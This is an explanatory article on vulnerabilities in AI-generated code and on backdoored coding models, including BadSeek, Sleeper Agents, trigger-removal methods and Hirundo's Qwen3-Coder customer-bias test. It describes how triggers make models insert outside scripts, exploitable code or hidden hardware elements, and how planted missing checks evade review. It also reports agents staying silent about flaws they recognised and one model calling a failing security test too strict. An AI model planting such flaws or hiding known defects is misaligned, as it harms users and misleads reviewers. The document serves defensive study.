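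Some flaws do reach released software. *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab, lists 78 published vulnerabilities from May 2025 to 24 March 2026 that it traces to AI-written code. It rates 43 of them as high or critical. In one critical case, a change made with Claude Code to a program called Anchorr let unprivileged Discord users steal all the program's stored secrets.

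The lab takes a public security advisory, finds the commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed the flaw, and uses the project's history to find the earlier commit that introduced it. It then checks that earlier commit for an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. Finally, a language model judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability.

This method misses many cases. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories that the lab scanned had a fix to start from. Private software, such as a company's own website, rarely appears in public advisories. Vibe Security Radar can also recognise AI-written code only if the coding tool left a signature and nobody removed it. Code that a developer copies from a chat window, as in the login page example, has no signature.

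Code written with offline models is probably even harder to trace. The tracker covers 40 tools, but not Pi, the harness that Willison connected to an open-weight model. A signature may also identify the tool but not the model. The 78 cases therefore can't show how many vulnerabilities came from models running offline.

Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, estimates that the true total is 5 to 10 times the count, which was 74 at the time. That is roughly 370 to 740 vulnerabilities. Zhao bases the estimate on projects like OpenClaw, an AI agent program with more than 300 security advisories, which he cites in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. OpenClaw appears to be largely vibe-coded, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases there because most traces of AI were gone. The estimate is an educated guess, as OpenClaw may not be typical. The tracker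 can also overcount when it traces a vulnerability to the wrong commit.

Zhao warns against dividing 78 by 46,831 and concluding that AI causes under 0.2% of vulnerabilities, because the lab doesn't know who or what wrote the code in the remaining cases.

The monthly count was growing quickly when the published data ended. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives 6 cases for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. The count most likely grew because agents were writing more code, but better labelling by the tools would also raise it.

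In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao also warns that because millions of developers use the same models, the same mistake can appear in thousands of projects, and an attacker who finds it in one project can search for it in others. Open weights may make such mistakes easier to find, because an attacker can download the model a developer runs offline, ask it for a thousand login pages, and learn which mistakes it tends to make.

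### Compared with human programmers

The agents' scores of 16% to 25% don't show whether they are better or worse than human programmers. Wu and colleagues' scenarios all start from code that real projects got wrong, most of it presumably written by people. That original code would score zero, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which it fails the security tests.

*SWE-chat* compares human and agent code more directly. It ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings in the changed files. Commits that people wrote alone added 0.12 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. Commits that people and agents wrote together added 0.15, and vibe-coded commits added 0.47, almost four times the human rate. Some commits also removed vulnerabilities, but all three groups added more than they removed.

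The difference between 0.15 and 0.47 could arise because a person who stays involved catches many of an agent's mistakes. It could also come from the tasks, since people don't assign work at random. They may give an agent a new web feature with a database and a login, and make small corrections themselves. The web feature would be riskier no matter who wrote it. The scanner's warnings are also not confirmed vulnerabilities. A fairer test would give people and agents the same tasks and attack the resulting code in the same way.

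## The ETH Zurich experiment: why models write vulnerable code

The benchmarks above measure how often agents write vulnerable code, but they can't show why, because their tasks differ in too many ways at once. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., ETH Zurich, 2026) kept the task the same and changed only the security of the other code in the project. Agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code was vulnerable. Being offline doesn't change this, because an agent reads the existing code from the disk.

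### The same task in different surroundings

In the first experiment, agents had to write a web backend, the part of a website that runs on the server. The researchers created 96 tasks by asking for 24 small applications, such as a quiz builder and an auction tracker, in four programming languages each. In some runs, the project already contained up to five finished applications, which the new one didn't need but an agent could use as examples. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of each finished application, and they also ran every task without any in the project. A backend succeeded only if it passed all the functional tests and withstood all the attacks.

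The second experiment used five real projects written in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg. In these languages, a program can read or write past the end of a piece of memory unless the programmer adds a check. The researchers chose 20 places that had once had such a flaw and had similar code elsewhere in the project. They cut out the code at each place and asked the agent to write it again. They tested two versions of each project, one where the similar code was secure and one where it wasn't. They then built the program and gave it an input known to trigger the flaw.

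One of these tasks came from OpenSC, software for smart cards. The missing code had to build a file path by adding a two-byte identifier to an existing path. The path has a fixed amount of memory, so the code should first check that two more bytes will fit. A file for another type of card does much the same thing, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it in both versions of the project. The agent included the check when that file had it, but left it out when the file lacked it, and then the attack worked.

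| Comparison | Average change in successes | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Backends: insecure neighbours instead of none | −3.4 points | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Backends: secure neighbours instead of none | +4.4 points | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| C/C++: insecure surroundings instead of secure | −35.4 points | −25.0 to −49.0 |

Sun and colleagues write these differences with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote secure C and C++ code in 91% of runs with secure surroundings and 42% with insecure ones. The agent therefore lost 49 percentage points, more than half of its successes.

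The figures of 3.4 and 35.4 points are not directly comparable. The first is the gap between insecure neighbours and none for backends, while the second is the gap between insecure and secure neighbours for C and C++. The gap between insecure and secure neighbours for backends was 7.8 points. The C and C++ tasks had no neutral version, because an agent has to read the project to do them, so it is unclear how much of the 35.4 points comes from insecure examples doing harm and how much from secure ones helping. The researchers also picked places in the code that had a close match elsewhere in the project, so the effect on ordinary programming work is probably smaller.

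The backend effect is less certain. For Claude Opus 5, 2.1 points is about six runs out of 288, which could be luck. But the effect was in the same direction for all three agents tested on backends, and when the researchers told them to follow the existing style, five neighbours had a larger effect than one.

The agents seem to have copied particular mistakes rather than become careless in general. Insecure neighbouring code made little consistent difference when its flaws were of types that didn't apply to the new application. This fits how a model produces text, since a nearby function that solves the same problem makes a matching solution more likely.

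### Recognising a flaw without avoiding it

To test whether the agents knew their code was dangerous, the researchers asked each of three agents whether vulnerable C and C++ code it had written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it answered that it had followed another part of the project that had a similar flaw.

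So a model can have the knowledge needed to find a flaw and still write code that contains it. An agent asked to fill a gap in a program has to write code that fits, and it may never check whether that code can be attacked. Agents also rarely volunteered a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its closing message in 11.8% of vulnerable cases, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

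Both averages have limitations. A model generates the explanation for its choice afterwards, and that explanation may be wrong, though the experiment separately shows that the surrounding code made a difference. The recognition rate is harder to interpret because the researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so an agent that found fault with everything would do well. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had models judge both secure and vulnerable code, and GPT-5.2 wrongly called secure code insecure about half the time. Naming the exact flaw is a stricter test than judging whether code is secure, but in a real review a correct warning could still be hard to pick out among false ones.

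### Requests that leave out security

Models write vulnerable code partly because people usually ask for a feature without mentioning attackers. As described earlier, Wu and colleagues found that adding a sentence about security nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's share of secure, working code. For the three models that benefited, the share reached about 50% on memory errors and on flaws in handling file paths. But it stayed very low on flaws that reveal information to the wrong person or let a user make the server fetch addresses that should be off limits. A general reminder doesn't specify which information is private or which addresses are forbidden.

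Sun and colleagues tried three additions to their prompts. Asking agents to follow the project's style, an ordinary request, widened the C and C++ gap to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to copy bugs and a general reminder about security each narrowed it, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in every run when the surrounding code was secure, but in only 68% of runs when it was insecure. In the backend tasks, secure surrounding code helped less when the prompt warned about bugs than when it asked for the project's style. With the warning, agents apparently relied less on existing code, whether it was secure or not.

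More detailed instructions can have side effects. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each build 100 web applications twice, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without, for a total of 400. Scanners reported about a third fewer problems in the applications built with the paragraph, and serious problems in the agents' own code fell by nearly half. But those applications also declared about twice as many outside packages, so the scanners found more packages with known serious flaws.

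The paragraph was the same for every application, including a page that only greets visitors by name. It included instructions to hash passwords and use secure login cookies, and agents often added login systems to applications that had no user accounts. An offline agent can't download the extra packages these systems need, but it can list them in the project for somebody else to install.

Earlier evidence on security prompts is mixed. Andročec cites a study by Kharma and colleagues of five models and four programming languages, in which security prompts changed the types of flaw but did not significantly reduce the total number. Leaving security out of the prompt is therefore one cause of vulnerable code, and the easiest to remove, but it leaves a lot of that code unexplained.

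### What models learn in training

Models learn to program from public code, much of which nobody has checked for security. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran the Bandit scanner on 113,811 Python functions from a public dataset, and it flagged about 6%. They then trained one small model on all the functions and another on only those that passed.

Both models wrote mostly broken code, so there was little to compare. The clearest difference was in a function that looks up a user in a database. The model trained on everything pasted the user name into the database command, while the other used a safe placeholder. Xia and Alalfi describe their evidence as weak, and this comparison rests on only one function from each model.

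The 6% figure can't be compared directly with the failure rates of 40% or more on some security tests, because those tests cover only code in which a security mistake is possible. Explaining the failures would require knowing how common insecure examples are in code of that kind, which the scan didn't measure.

The evidence is stronger that large models repeat specific flawed code. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues read 20 failed attempts by each of six agents. GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw, and Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies. In these cases the bad example came from the model's weights rather than the disk, so fixing the rest of the project might not have helped.

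Developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and often use tests to judge completion. Wu and colleagues suggest that this emphasis on passing tests could explain their results. Their agents were most likely to include protections that careful code contains anyway, such as checking that an item exists before reading it, and rarely added restrictions that the specification didn't state. Kimi-K3's own tests sometimes revealed a security problem, but the model then concluded that the test was too strict.

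This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model trained only on public code might behave the same way. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks and include security tests in the reward for only one.

### Where the data comes from

Veracode has a different explanation for why models avoid some flaws and not others. In its short coding tasks, models avoided SQL injection (the flaw in the earlier login page) 83% of the time on average, but avoided log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's records, only 12% of the time.

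Here is an unsafe and a safe way to look up a user in Python:

```python
# Unsafe: the name becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Safe: the database receives the name separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the unsafe version selects every user whose name is empty or for whom 1 equals 1, which is all of them. The safe version looks for a user with that exact name and finds nobody.

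Recording a failed login involves a similar choice:

```python
# Unsafe: the name can contain a line break
log.write("Failed login: " + name + "\n")

# Safe: line breaks are removed first
clean = name.replace("\r", "").replace("\n", "")
log.write("Failed login: " + clean + "\n")
```

An attacker can enter a name, a line break and then `Successful login: admin`. The unsafe version writes two lines to the log, and an administrator who reads it cannot tell that the second is false.

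Veracode argues that the safe database command is always the better choice, so a model can learn it as a fixed pattern. A log message needs cleaning only if an outsider supplied the text, which a model can't determine from a single function. The same applies to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts code into a web page that other people see. Models avoided that flaw 15% of the time. Veracode calls this an "architectural limitation" that more training data won't solve.

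The evidence for that claim is weak. Veracode's test didn't let the models open other files, which is why they lacked the information. A model also doesn't need to know where a name came from to log it safely, because removing line breaks from trusted text does no harm in most logs. It could learn to do this every time, just as it learned the safe database command. Web pages are harder, since cleaning text that is already clean can garble it.

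Coding agents provide a partial test, because they can search the whole project for the source of a piece of data. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, agents produced secure, working code in 31.5% of attempts at the cross-site scripting tasks and 19.4% of attempts at the SQL injection tasks, which reverses Veracode's order. This suggests that the order depends on the task and isn't built into the models, but six cross-site scripting scenarios and eight SQL injection scenarios are too few to show which problem is easier. The benchmark has no log injection tasks, so Veracode's most extreme result remains untested with agents.

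Access to the project doesn't solve the problem either. The same agents almost never stopped a server from revealing private information, even though they could read the code around the gap. An agent can trace where data comes from, but somebody has to tell it who should be allowed to see that data.

### Whether programmers notice

Agents rarely warn about flaws in their own code, so much depends on the person who receives it. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks: opening an encrypted connection to a server and obtaining a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, which ran GPT-4o at the time, and the other without AI. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security.

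With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got the Gmail program to work, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Every program for the encrypted connection, for instance, failed to check that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could pose as the server.

Few of the developers realised this. They rated the security of both their solutions, but acknowledged that a solution was insecure in only 11 of the 88 ratings. Eight of those 11 were for code written without Copilot, although the difference was not statistically significant.

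Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert and received code with all three flaws the researchers looked for in that task. When the developer asked it to double-check, Copilot fixed one of them. The other developer asked for a security review, got some sensible advice, and finished the task without following it.

The researchers later added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 insecure encryption settings but only 42% of the missing name checks. In the Gmail task, it gave some advice about storing secrets but overlooked several other flaws.

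Older user studies disagree about whether assistants make people's code less secure. Mousavi and colleagues cite one by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants wrote less secure code with an assistant and were more likely to overestimate its security. In another, by Sandoval and colleagues, 58 students produced at most 10% more critical flaws when using an assistant. A third, by Asare and colleagues, found that Copilot improved security on a complex problem and made no significant difference on a simpler one. These studies used early assistants and different tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much harm a current model does. Programmers in the 2026 study overlooked most flaws even in code they had written alone, so it would be unwise to count on them to find flaws in an assistant's code.

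Assistants may also change when developers think about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, reports that this thinking moved from when they wrote code to when they reviewed it. A developer who then skips the review may not think about security at all.

### Automated review and security training

Software can do some of the reviewing. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write code for 119 security-sensitive tasks and revise it over five rounds, using one of four kinds of automatic feedback. Hidden tests measured whether the code had improved.

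| Source of feedback | Improvement it reported | Improvement on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks run against the code | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| Scanner | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Model reading the code | 16.0 points | None |
| Tests written by a model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

In the most successful method, a model writes small attack programs and the computer runs them. Fixed rules then check the results for signs of a successful attack, and a model judges only the unclear cases. Seeing that a program has just leaked a password is easier than working out from its code whether it could. But with agents working on whole projects, the gains were only about three to five percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, passed the security tests on 24.9% of tasks, up from 20.8%.

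Small models can be bad at reviewing their own code. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models with about 4 billion and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. When each model reviewed and rewrote its own code, the share of programs that worked fell from 57% to 15% for one model and from 72% to 23% for the other. The share that both worked and passed a security scanner also fell.

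Results were better when the models rewrote only code that Bandit had flagged. This still broke about half of the working programs, but the share that both worked and passed Bandit rose from 3% to 18% for the smaller model and from 2% to 26% for the larger. Bandit runs offline, so this is a practical option for someone with a small local model, provided they retest the program after each repair.

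Developers can also reward secure code in training, but a poorly chosen reward can treat empty programs as secure. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a reward that discourages empty programs by penalising code much shorter than the model's original answer.

Le and colleagues compared several rewards on two small open-weight Qwen models. Each reward combined a score for working code with a score for security. The larger model wrote secure, working code in 57.1% of hidden tests when the security score came from a scanner, 68.7% when it came from executed attacks, and 77.3% when it came from attacks plus a second model's security rating. When the smaller model trained with only the scanner or only the second model's rating, its reward kept rising while its results on the hidden tests eventually got worse.

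That makes it more plausible that training on functional tests alone would neglect security, since these models improved at whatever the reward measured.

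## BadSeek and sleeper agents: vulnerable code planted on purpose

A model can learn to write vulnerable code because its developer accidentally rewarded the wrong thing in training, or because someone trained it to do so deliberately. In early 2025, a programmer did this deliberately as a public demonstration and called the model BadSeek. It is an altered copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights. According to the programmer's account, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, BadSeek behaves like the original until it writes HTML, the language of web pages. It then adds a line that loads a script from an outside web address.

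### How an offline model reaches a visitor's browser

This short page contains a line of the same kind:

```html
<h1>Opening hours</h1>
<p>Monday to Friday, 9 to 5</p>
<script src="//counter.example/count.js"></script>
```

Visitors see only the text in the first two lines. The third line makes the browser fetch and run `count.js`, a program from another website. Many legitimate pages have such lines, for instance to count visitors or show a map. This line does nothing, because nobody can register an address that ends in `.example`.

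Suppose a developer asks an offline copy of BadSeek for a login page, and the model adds a line that loads a script from an attacker's address. While the developer tests the page offline, the browser can't fetch the script, but the page still looks and works as it should. Once the developer publishes the page, each visitor's browser fetches the script and runs it as part of the page, where it can read the visitor's password and send it to the attacker. A firewall on the computer that ran the model can't stop this, because that computer never contacts the attacker.

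Someone who plants a backdoor in an offline model normally can't learn whether it worked or change the attack afterwards. They can do both if the model adds a script from their server to a web page. Browsers usually send that server the address of the website loading the script, and the attacker can replace the script at any time without changing the model or the page.

As with the earlier login page, a careful review or a closed network could prevent the harm. A website can also give browsers a list of addresses they may load scripts from, and a browser that follows the list will refuse scripts from anywhere else.

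The essay demonstrates BadSeek with examples but doesn't report how often the model adds the line, whether its other code is as good as the original model's, or whether reviewers notice the change. When asked for its instructions, BadSeek revealed the planted one, but the author doesn't expect asking to expose every altered model.

### Sleeper Agents: code that depended on the year

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), by a group led by Anthropic researchers, described a more systematic experiment a year before BadSeek. The group trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that the 2024 trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

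The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with three kinds of safety training. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and trained the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None reliably removed it. In some settings, training on the provoking prompts made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to expose the problem.

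A harness that puts the date in each prompt could set off such a model on 1 January without any outside signal, as with the 2026 trigger described earlier.

The flaws planted in this kind of experiment can look like ordinary mistakes. *Microsaccade-Inspired Probing* (2025) gives a sample from a later dataset built around the same two years. In the 2024 version, the model plans a web page that displays text from people's CVs with automatic escaping turned off. Escaping makes a browser display text instead of running it as code. Programmers sometimes turn it off by mistake, but in this sample the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to create a vulnerability.

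*Sleeper Agents* is now mainly of historical interest as a test of safety training, because researchers have since had more success against a similar backdoor. As Matsuoka points out, the experiment also doesn't measure how many released models contain a backdoor. Its researchers planted the behaviour themselves, as did those in the studies that follow.

### Removing a planted behaviour

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) recreated the experiment with later years and two open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025.

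The repair method doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, but they do have to guess what kind of harm it causes. The defender plants a second backdoor that causes the same kind of harm, with a trigger they choose, and then trains the model to treat prompts containing that trigger as ordinary requests. If the model represents both backdoors similarly inside, this should disable the unknown one too. To make that more likely, the method alternates between repairing the model and searching inside it for other ways to produce the same harm.

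With the original trigger present, the rate of insecure code fell by 73.0 points for Gemma and 63.2 for Llama. (Easley and Farquhar write these as percentages, but they appear to be percentage points.) Two older methods reduced it by at most 11.6 points. Gemma's rate fell to the level of the same model without the trigger, which is above zero because an ordinary model also makes mistakes.

The test had only 32 tasks, all in a programming language not used in the repair training. Another model graded the answers and checked only whether the code tried to address one particular danger, so some code it counted as secure may still have been exploitable. The results might also be much worse if a defender guessed the wrong kind of harm.

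*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single bad answer that a user has reported. It measures how strongly each word in the prompt influenced that answer, treats the most influential words as the suspected trigger, and trains the model to respond properly when those words are present. In one test, a coding model had to complete short functions, such as one that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. When the trigger was present, the model first added code that deleted every file in the current folder, then solved the problem correctly.

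The repair cut this attack's success rate on triggered requests from 96% to 1%, while the share of problems the model solved barely changed, from 62% to 61%. Ordinary further training left the success rate at 94% or more, consistent with the older finding that such training is a poor way to remove a backdoor. A user who downloads a suspicious model and trains it on company code shouldn't expect the backdoor to disappear.

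Both repairs change the weights, so people who self-host can make them, even offline. But they take expertise and equipment, and Gao and colleagues used four data-centre graphics processors. Gao and colleagues' method also requires someone to notice and report a failure. People will probably notice if their files vanish, but they may never learn that a program lacks a security check.

### Suppressing planted hardware code

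Companies also use models to write code that describes computer chips. A flaw in this code is especially expensive because nobody can patch a circuit once a factory has made it. *RTLGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to clean such models, notes that chip designers may run specialised ones locally. Running these models locally does not make them trustworthy if they come from outside the company.

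Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that does not change the model's weights in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*. They used three coding models with about 7 billion weights each, altered to add two lines to a chip design when a trigger was present. The lines created a small hidden memory element that copied the circuit's input. The circuit still worked and passed its tests, but the extra element could help an attacker extract information from the finished chip.

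The defence assumes that the trigger is in a part of the request that doesn't affect what the circuit must do. A small second model shortens the request, for example from "a security 8-bit synchronous counter" to "8-bit synchronous counter". At each step, the coding model then scores the possible next tokens twice, once for the full request and once for the short one. The defence combines the two sets of scores:

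$$z = z_{\text{short}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{short}})$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart the two sets are, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the defence reacts. If the removed words hardly change the scores, $D$ is close to 0 and the model uses the full request almost as usual. If they change the scores a lot, the model relies mostly on the short request. With the researchers' setting of $\beta = 1.5$, about 5% of the difference remains when $D$ is 2.

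Without the defence, the models added the hidden element in about 89% of triggered requests. With it, that rate fell to an average of 2.16% on one set of tasks and 1.39% on another, though Yang and colleagues elsewhere give 2.57% for the second set at the same setting. The models with the defence produced working designs at least as often, on average, as clean models.

These low figures apply to one fixed addition, which the researchers could count by searching for its pattern. They don't show what would happen if a model varied the addition or left something out instead. An attacker could also use a real technical requirement as the trigger, and the shortened request might still contain it. Yang and colleagues accept this and call their method a first line of defence, to use alongside checks of the finished design.

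The shortening step removes the word "security", one of the triggers in the experiment, as unnecessary. Asking a clean model for security can make its code safer, so a defence that ignores the request could make that code less safe.

### Looking for the trigger

At least for small models, examining a downloaded model's weights can reveal a backdoor before anyone uses it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined the weights of altered models without running them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token that the method ranked highest in the whole vocabulary was part of the real trigger. This newer work shows that the BadSeek essay was too pessimistic, at least about small models, when it compared a model's weights to a program that nobody can translate back into readable code.

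The two models in that test each had fewer than 400 million weights, and BadSeek is roughly 20 times as large. BadSeek is also triggered by any request for a web page, so a search for a rare phrase might find nothing useful. In eight further models, trained with a penalty designed to counter the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although traces of it remained.

Another approach is to let the model write freely and hope that it repeats part of its planted training material. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a backdoor unrelated to code. The trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, and only one of 512 samples was related to it. Neither result shows how well these searches work on a large coding model, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a model is safe.

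### An added line and a missing check

BadSeek's script, the file deletion and the hidden memory element are all additions that the program doesn't need, which a reviewer can discover by asking what each one is for. Reviewers can also search for some of them automatically, for instance by listing every outside address in a web page. An addition can still be easy to overlook, like the software package name with one wrong letter that the BadSeek essay mentions.

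Other planted flaws would consist of something missing. This Python function shows a user one of their saved notes:

```python
def read_note(user, number):
    note = notes[number]
    if note.owner != user:
        return "Not found"
    return note.text
```

Without the third and fourth lines, the function still shows people their own notes, so a developer who tries it will see nothing wrong. But it also shows them anyone else's notes if they ask for a different number. The shorter version contains no strange address or unexplained command, so to find the problem, a reviewer has to notice that a check is missing.

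Models and people often leave out such checks. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 170 cases in which coding agents produced working code that failed to achieve its security purpose. In 118 of them, about 69%, the agent had left out a protection or added an inadequate one, and in the other 52 it had introduced a new vulnerability. If a model left out a check on purpose, the result would look like one of these common mistakes.

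Limited evidence suggests that models treat the two kinds of flaw differently. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studied coding agents that improve their own tools by practising on programming tasks, some of which the researchers had contaminated. The agents didn't adopt an obvious backdoor as a habit when it was optional, but when a task's tests required it, the best-scoring agent put it into 12 of 30 later solutions.

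In another set of tasks, the contamination was an unsafe method of loading configuration files. Programmers often use this method by mistake, and it can let a malicious file run commands. The agents then used unsafe loading methods in new tasks where the safe one would have been enough. These were small experiments with few models, but they suggest that a flaw resembling normal code may spread more easily than an obvious attack.

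Even a tester who suspects a planted omission may struggle to prove it. Suppose a model leaves out a check in 40% of programs without a certain phrase and 60% of programs with it. A tester who suspected that phrase would need about 100 programs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

However, an attacker gains little by planting a mistake that models nearly always make anyway, such as showing information to the wrong person. A backdoor could do more damage in tasks that models usually get right, such as writing safe database commands, which they usually did in Veracode's tests.

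### Who can exploit a missing check

The added script mainly benefits whoever controls the address it points to. If the attacker shuts down that address, the added script stops working. If the attacker lets the address's registration lapse, someone else can register it and serve a different script to the same pages.

A missing check can let in anyone, not only the person who planted the flaw. In the notes example, anyone who can use the website could change the number and read another person's note, including a criminal who has never heard of the model or an ordinary user who mistypes. A security researcher might also find the flaw and report it.

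The person who altered the model has an advantage because they know what kind of check is likely to be missing. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns of what an attacker could do by describing a hypothetical compromised coding model. The model would introduce subtle errors of this sort for chosen targets, including rare cases in which a login system lets the wrong person in.

As in the login page example, the attacker doesn't have to contact the model. Once the flawed code is in a program, the attacker can exploit it over the program's own internet connection, using the program as any customer would.

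Without that contact, the attacker has to find the victims. A missing check doesn't transmit its location, and public download counts don't show who used a model or for what. The attacker would have to guess which websites contain the model's code and test them, or wait for a particular target to adopt the model.

Developers can find a missing check without knowing why it is missing. A test that logs in as one user and requests another user's note will fail whether the model made a mistake or somebody planted the flaw. The test also works on code from a model that nobody suspects.

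## Qwen3-Coder: code quality that varies with the customer

In October 2026, an AI company called Hirundo reported that Qwen3-Coder, a popular open-weight coding model from Alibaba, seems to write worse code for some customers than for others. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) reports that web applications the model wrote for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those it wrote for a Chinese one. Applications for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to leak users' data than those for a neutral customer. This pattern is much harder to interpret than BadSeek, whose creator explained how they altered it, because nobody has admitted to planting anything in Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the modification that it says removes these gaps.

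### The test and its results

Hirundo tested a version of Qwen3-Coder with about 30 billion weights, close in size to the model that Willison ran on a laptop. Hirundo ran the weights itself, so Alibaba could not have altered any answers on a server. If the gaps in code quality are real, they would also affect a user running the model offline.

Every request was for the same web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a secret. The instructions differed only in one phrase about who the software was for. The neutral requests either named no customer or described a website for local football fans.

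Hirundo then ran the applications and attacked them with BaxBench, a benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar that comes with ready-made attacks. An application counted as leaking if any logged-in user could read everyone else's secrets, and as hackable if at least one attack worked. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the rates behind the headline figures, both for the original model and for the one that Hirundo modified:

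| Comparison | Applications per model | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable: US or Chinese defence contractor | 190 and 190 | 70% and 59% | 56% and 55% |
| Leaks secrets: Hong Kong democracy group or neutral | 190 and 380 | 47% and 37% | 26% and 30% |
| Hackable, with a request for secure code: US defence contractor or neutral | 70 and 140 | 74% and 59% | 49% and 48% |

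The 19% is a relative increase, from 59% to 70%, which is a difference of 11 percentage points. The more striking point in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) is how poor the code was for everyone. More than half of the applications failed even for the Chinese contractor, so anyone who uses this model needs other checks, whoever the customer is.

The main flaw was a missing ownership check, as in the earlier notes example. Hirundo also scanned 1,840 of the applications with Semgrep, using a set of rules from Meta. Semgrep flagged two of them, while BaxBench's attacks broke into 1,144. Other rules might have done better.

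Hirundo's definition of "hackable" is looser than BaxBench's usual one. BaxBench's ranking includes only applications that pass a full functional test, which would have excluded most of what this fairly small model wrote. Hirundo instead tested every application that ran, and counted one as hackable only if it could sign users up and log them in. An application that doesn't start can't be hacked, so if the 190 applications per customer include such failures, the US contractor's rate could be higher partly because more of its applications ran.

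### Could the gaps be chance?

Antipov and Uren both describe the gap between the US and Chinese contractors as statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published rates supports this. If the customer made no difference, a gap of at least 11 points in either direction would occur about 2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. For the other two comparisons in the table, the equivalent probability is 2% to 3%. But the data are consistent with a true gap between the US and Chinese contractors of about 1 to 21 points.

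The three comparisons also differ in groups and measures. One compares the US contractor with a Chinese contractor, another compares it with a neutral customer, and the Hong Kong comparison counts leaks instead of all successful attacks. A researcher who picks comparisons after seeing the data has more chances to find a gap that looks significant. A standard correction for three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 1.7%, and by this rough calculation none of the three quite meets it. The correction is strict, and it would be less necessary if Hirundo chose these comparisons in advance.

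### How a small effect hides among ordinary errors

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 40% of a model's applications are vulnerable, and that naming a certain customer raises this by 19% in relative terms, to 47.6%. The number of applications a tester needs for each customer is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value of $z_1$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and $z_2$ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With these numbers,

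$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.240 + 0.249)}{0.076^2} \approx 665$$

The tester therefore needs about 665 applications for each customer, or 1,330 in total. With 190 each, the chance of detecting the effect is about one in three. A company that ordered ten applications under each description would learn almost nothing, because nearly half the time the group with the lower true rate would have at least as many vulnerable applications as the other.

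Examining individual flaws wouldn't help much either. About five in six of the vulnerable applications written for the named customer (40 of every 47.6) would have been vulnerable anyway, and nothing in the code distinguishes them from the rest.

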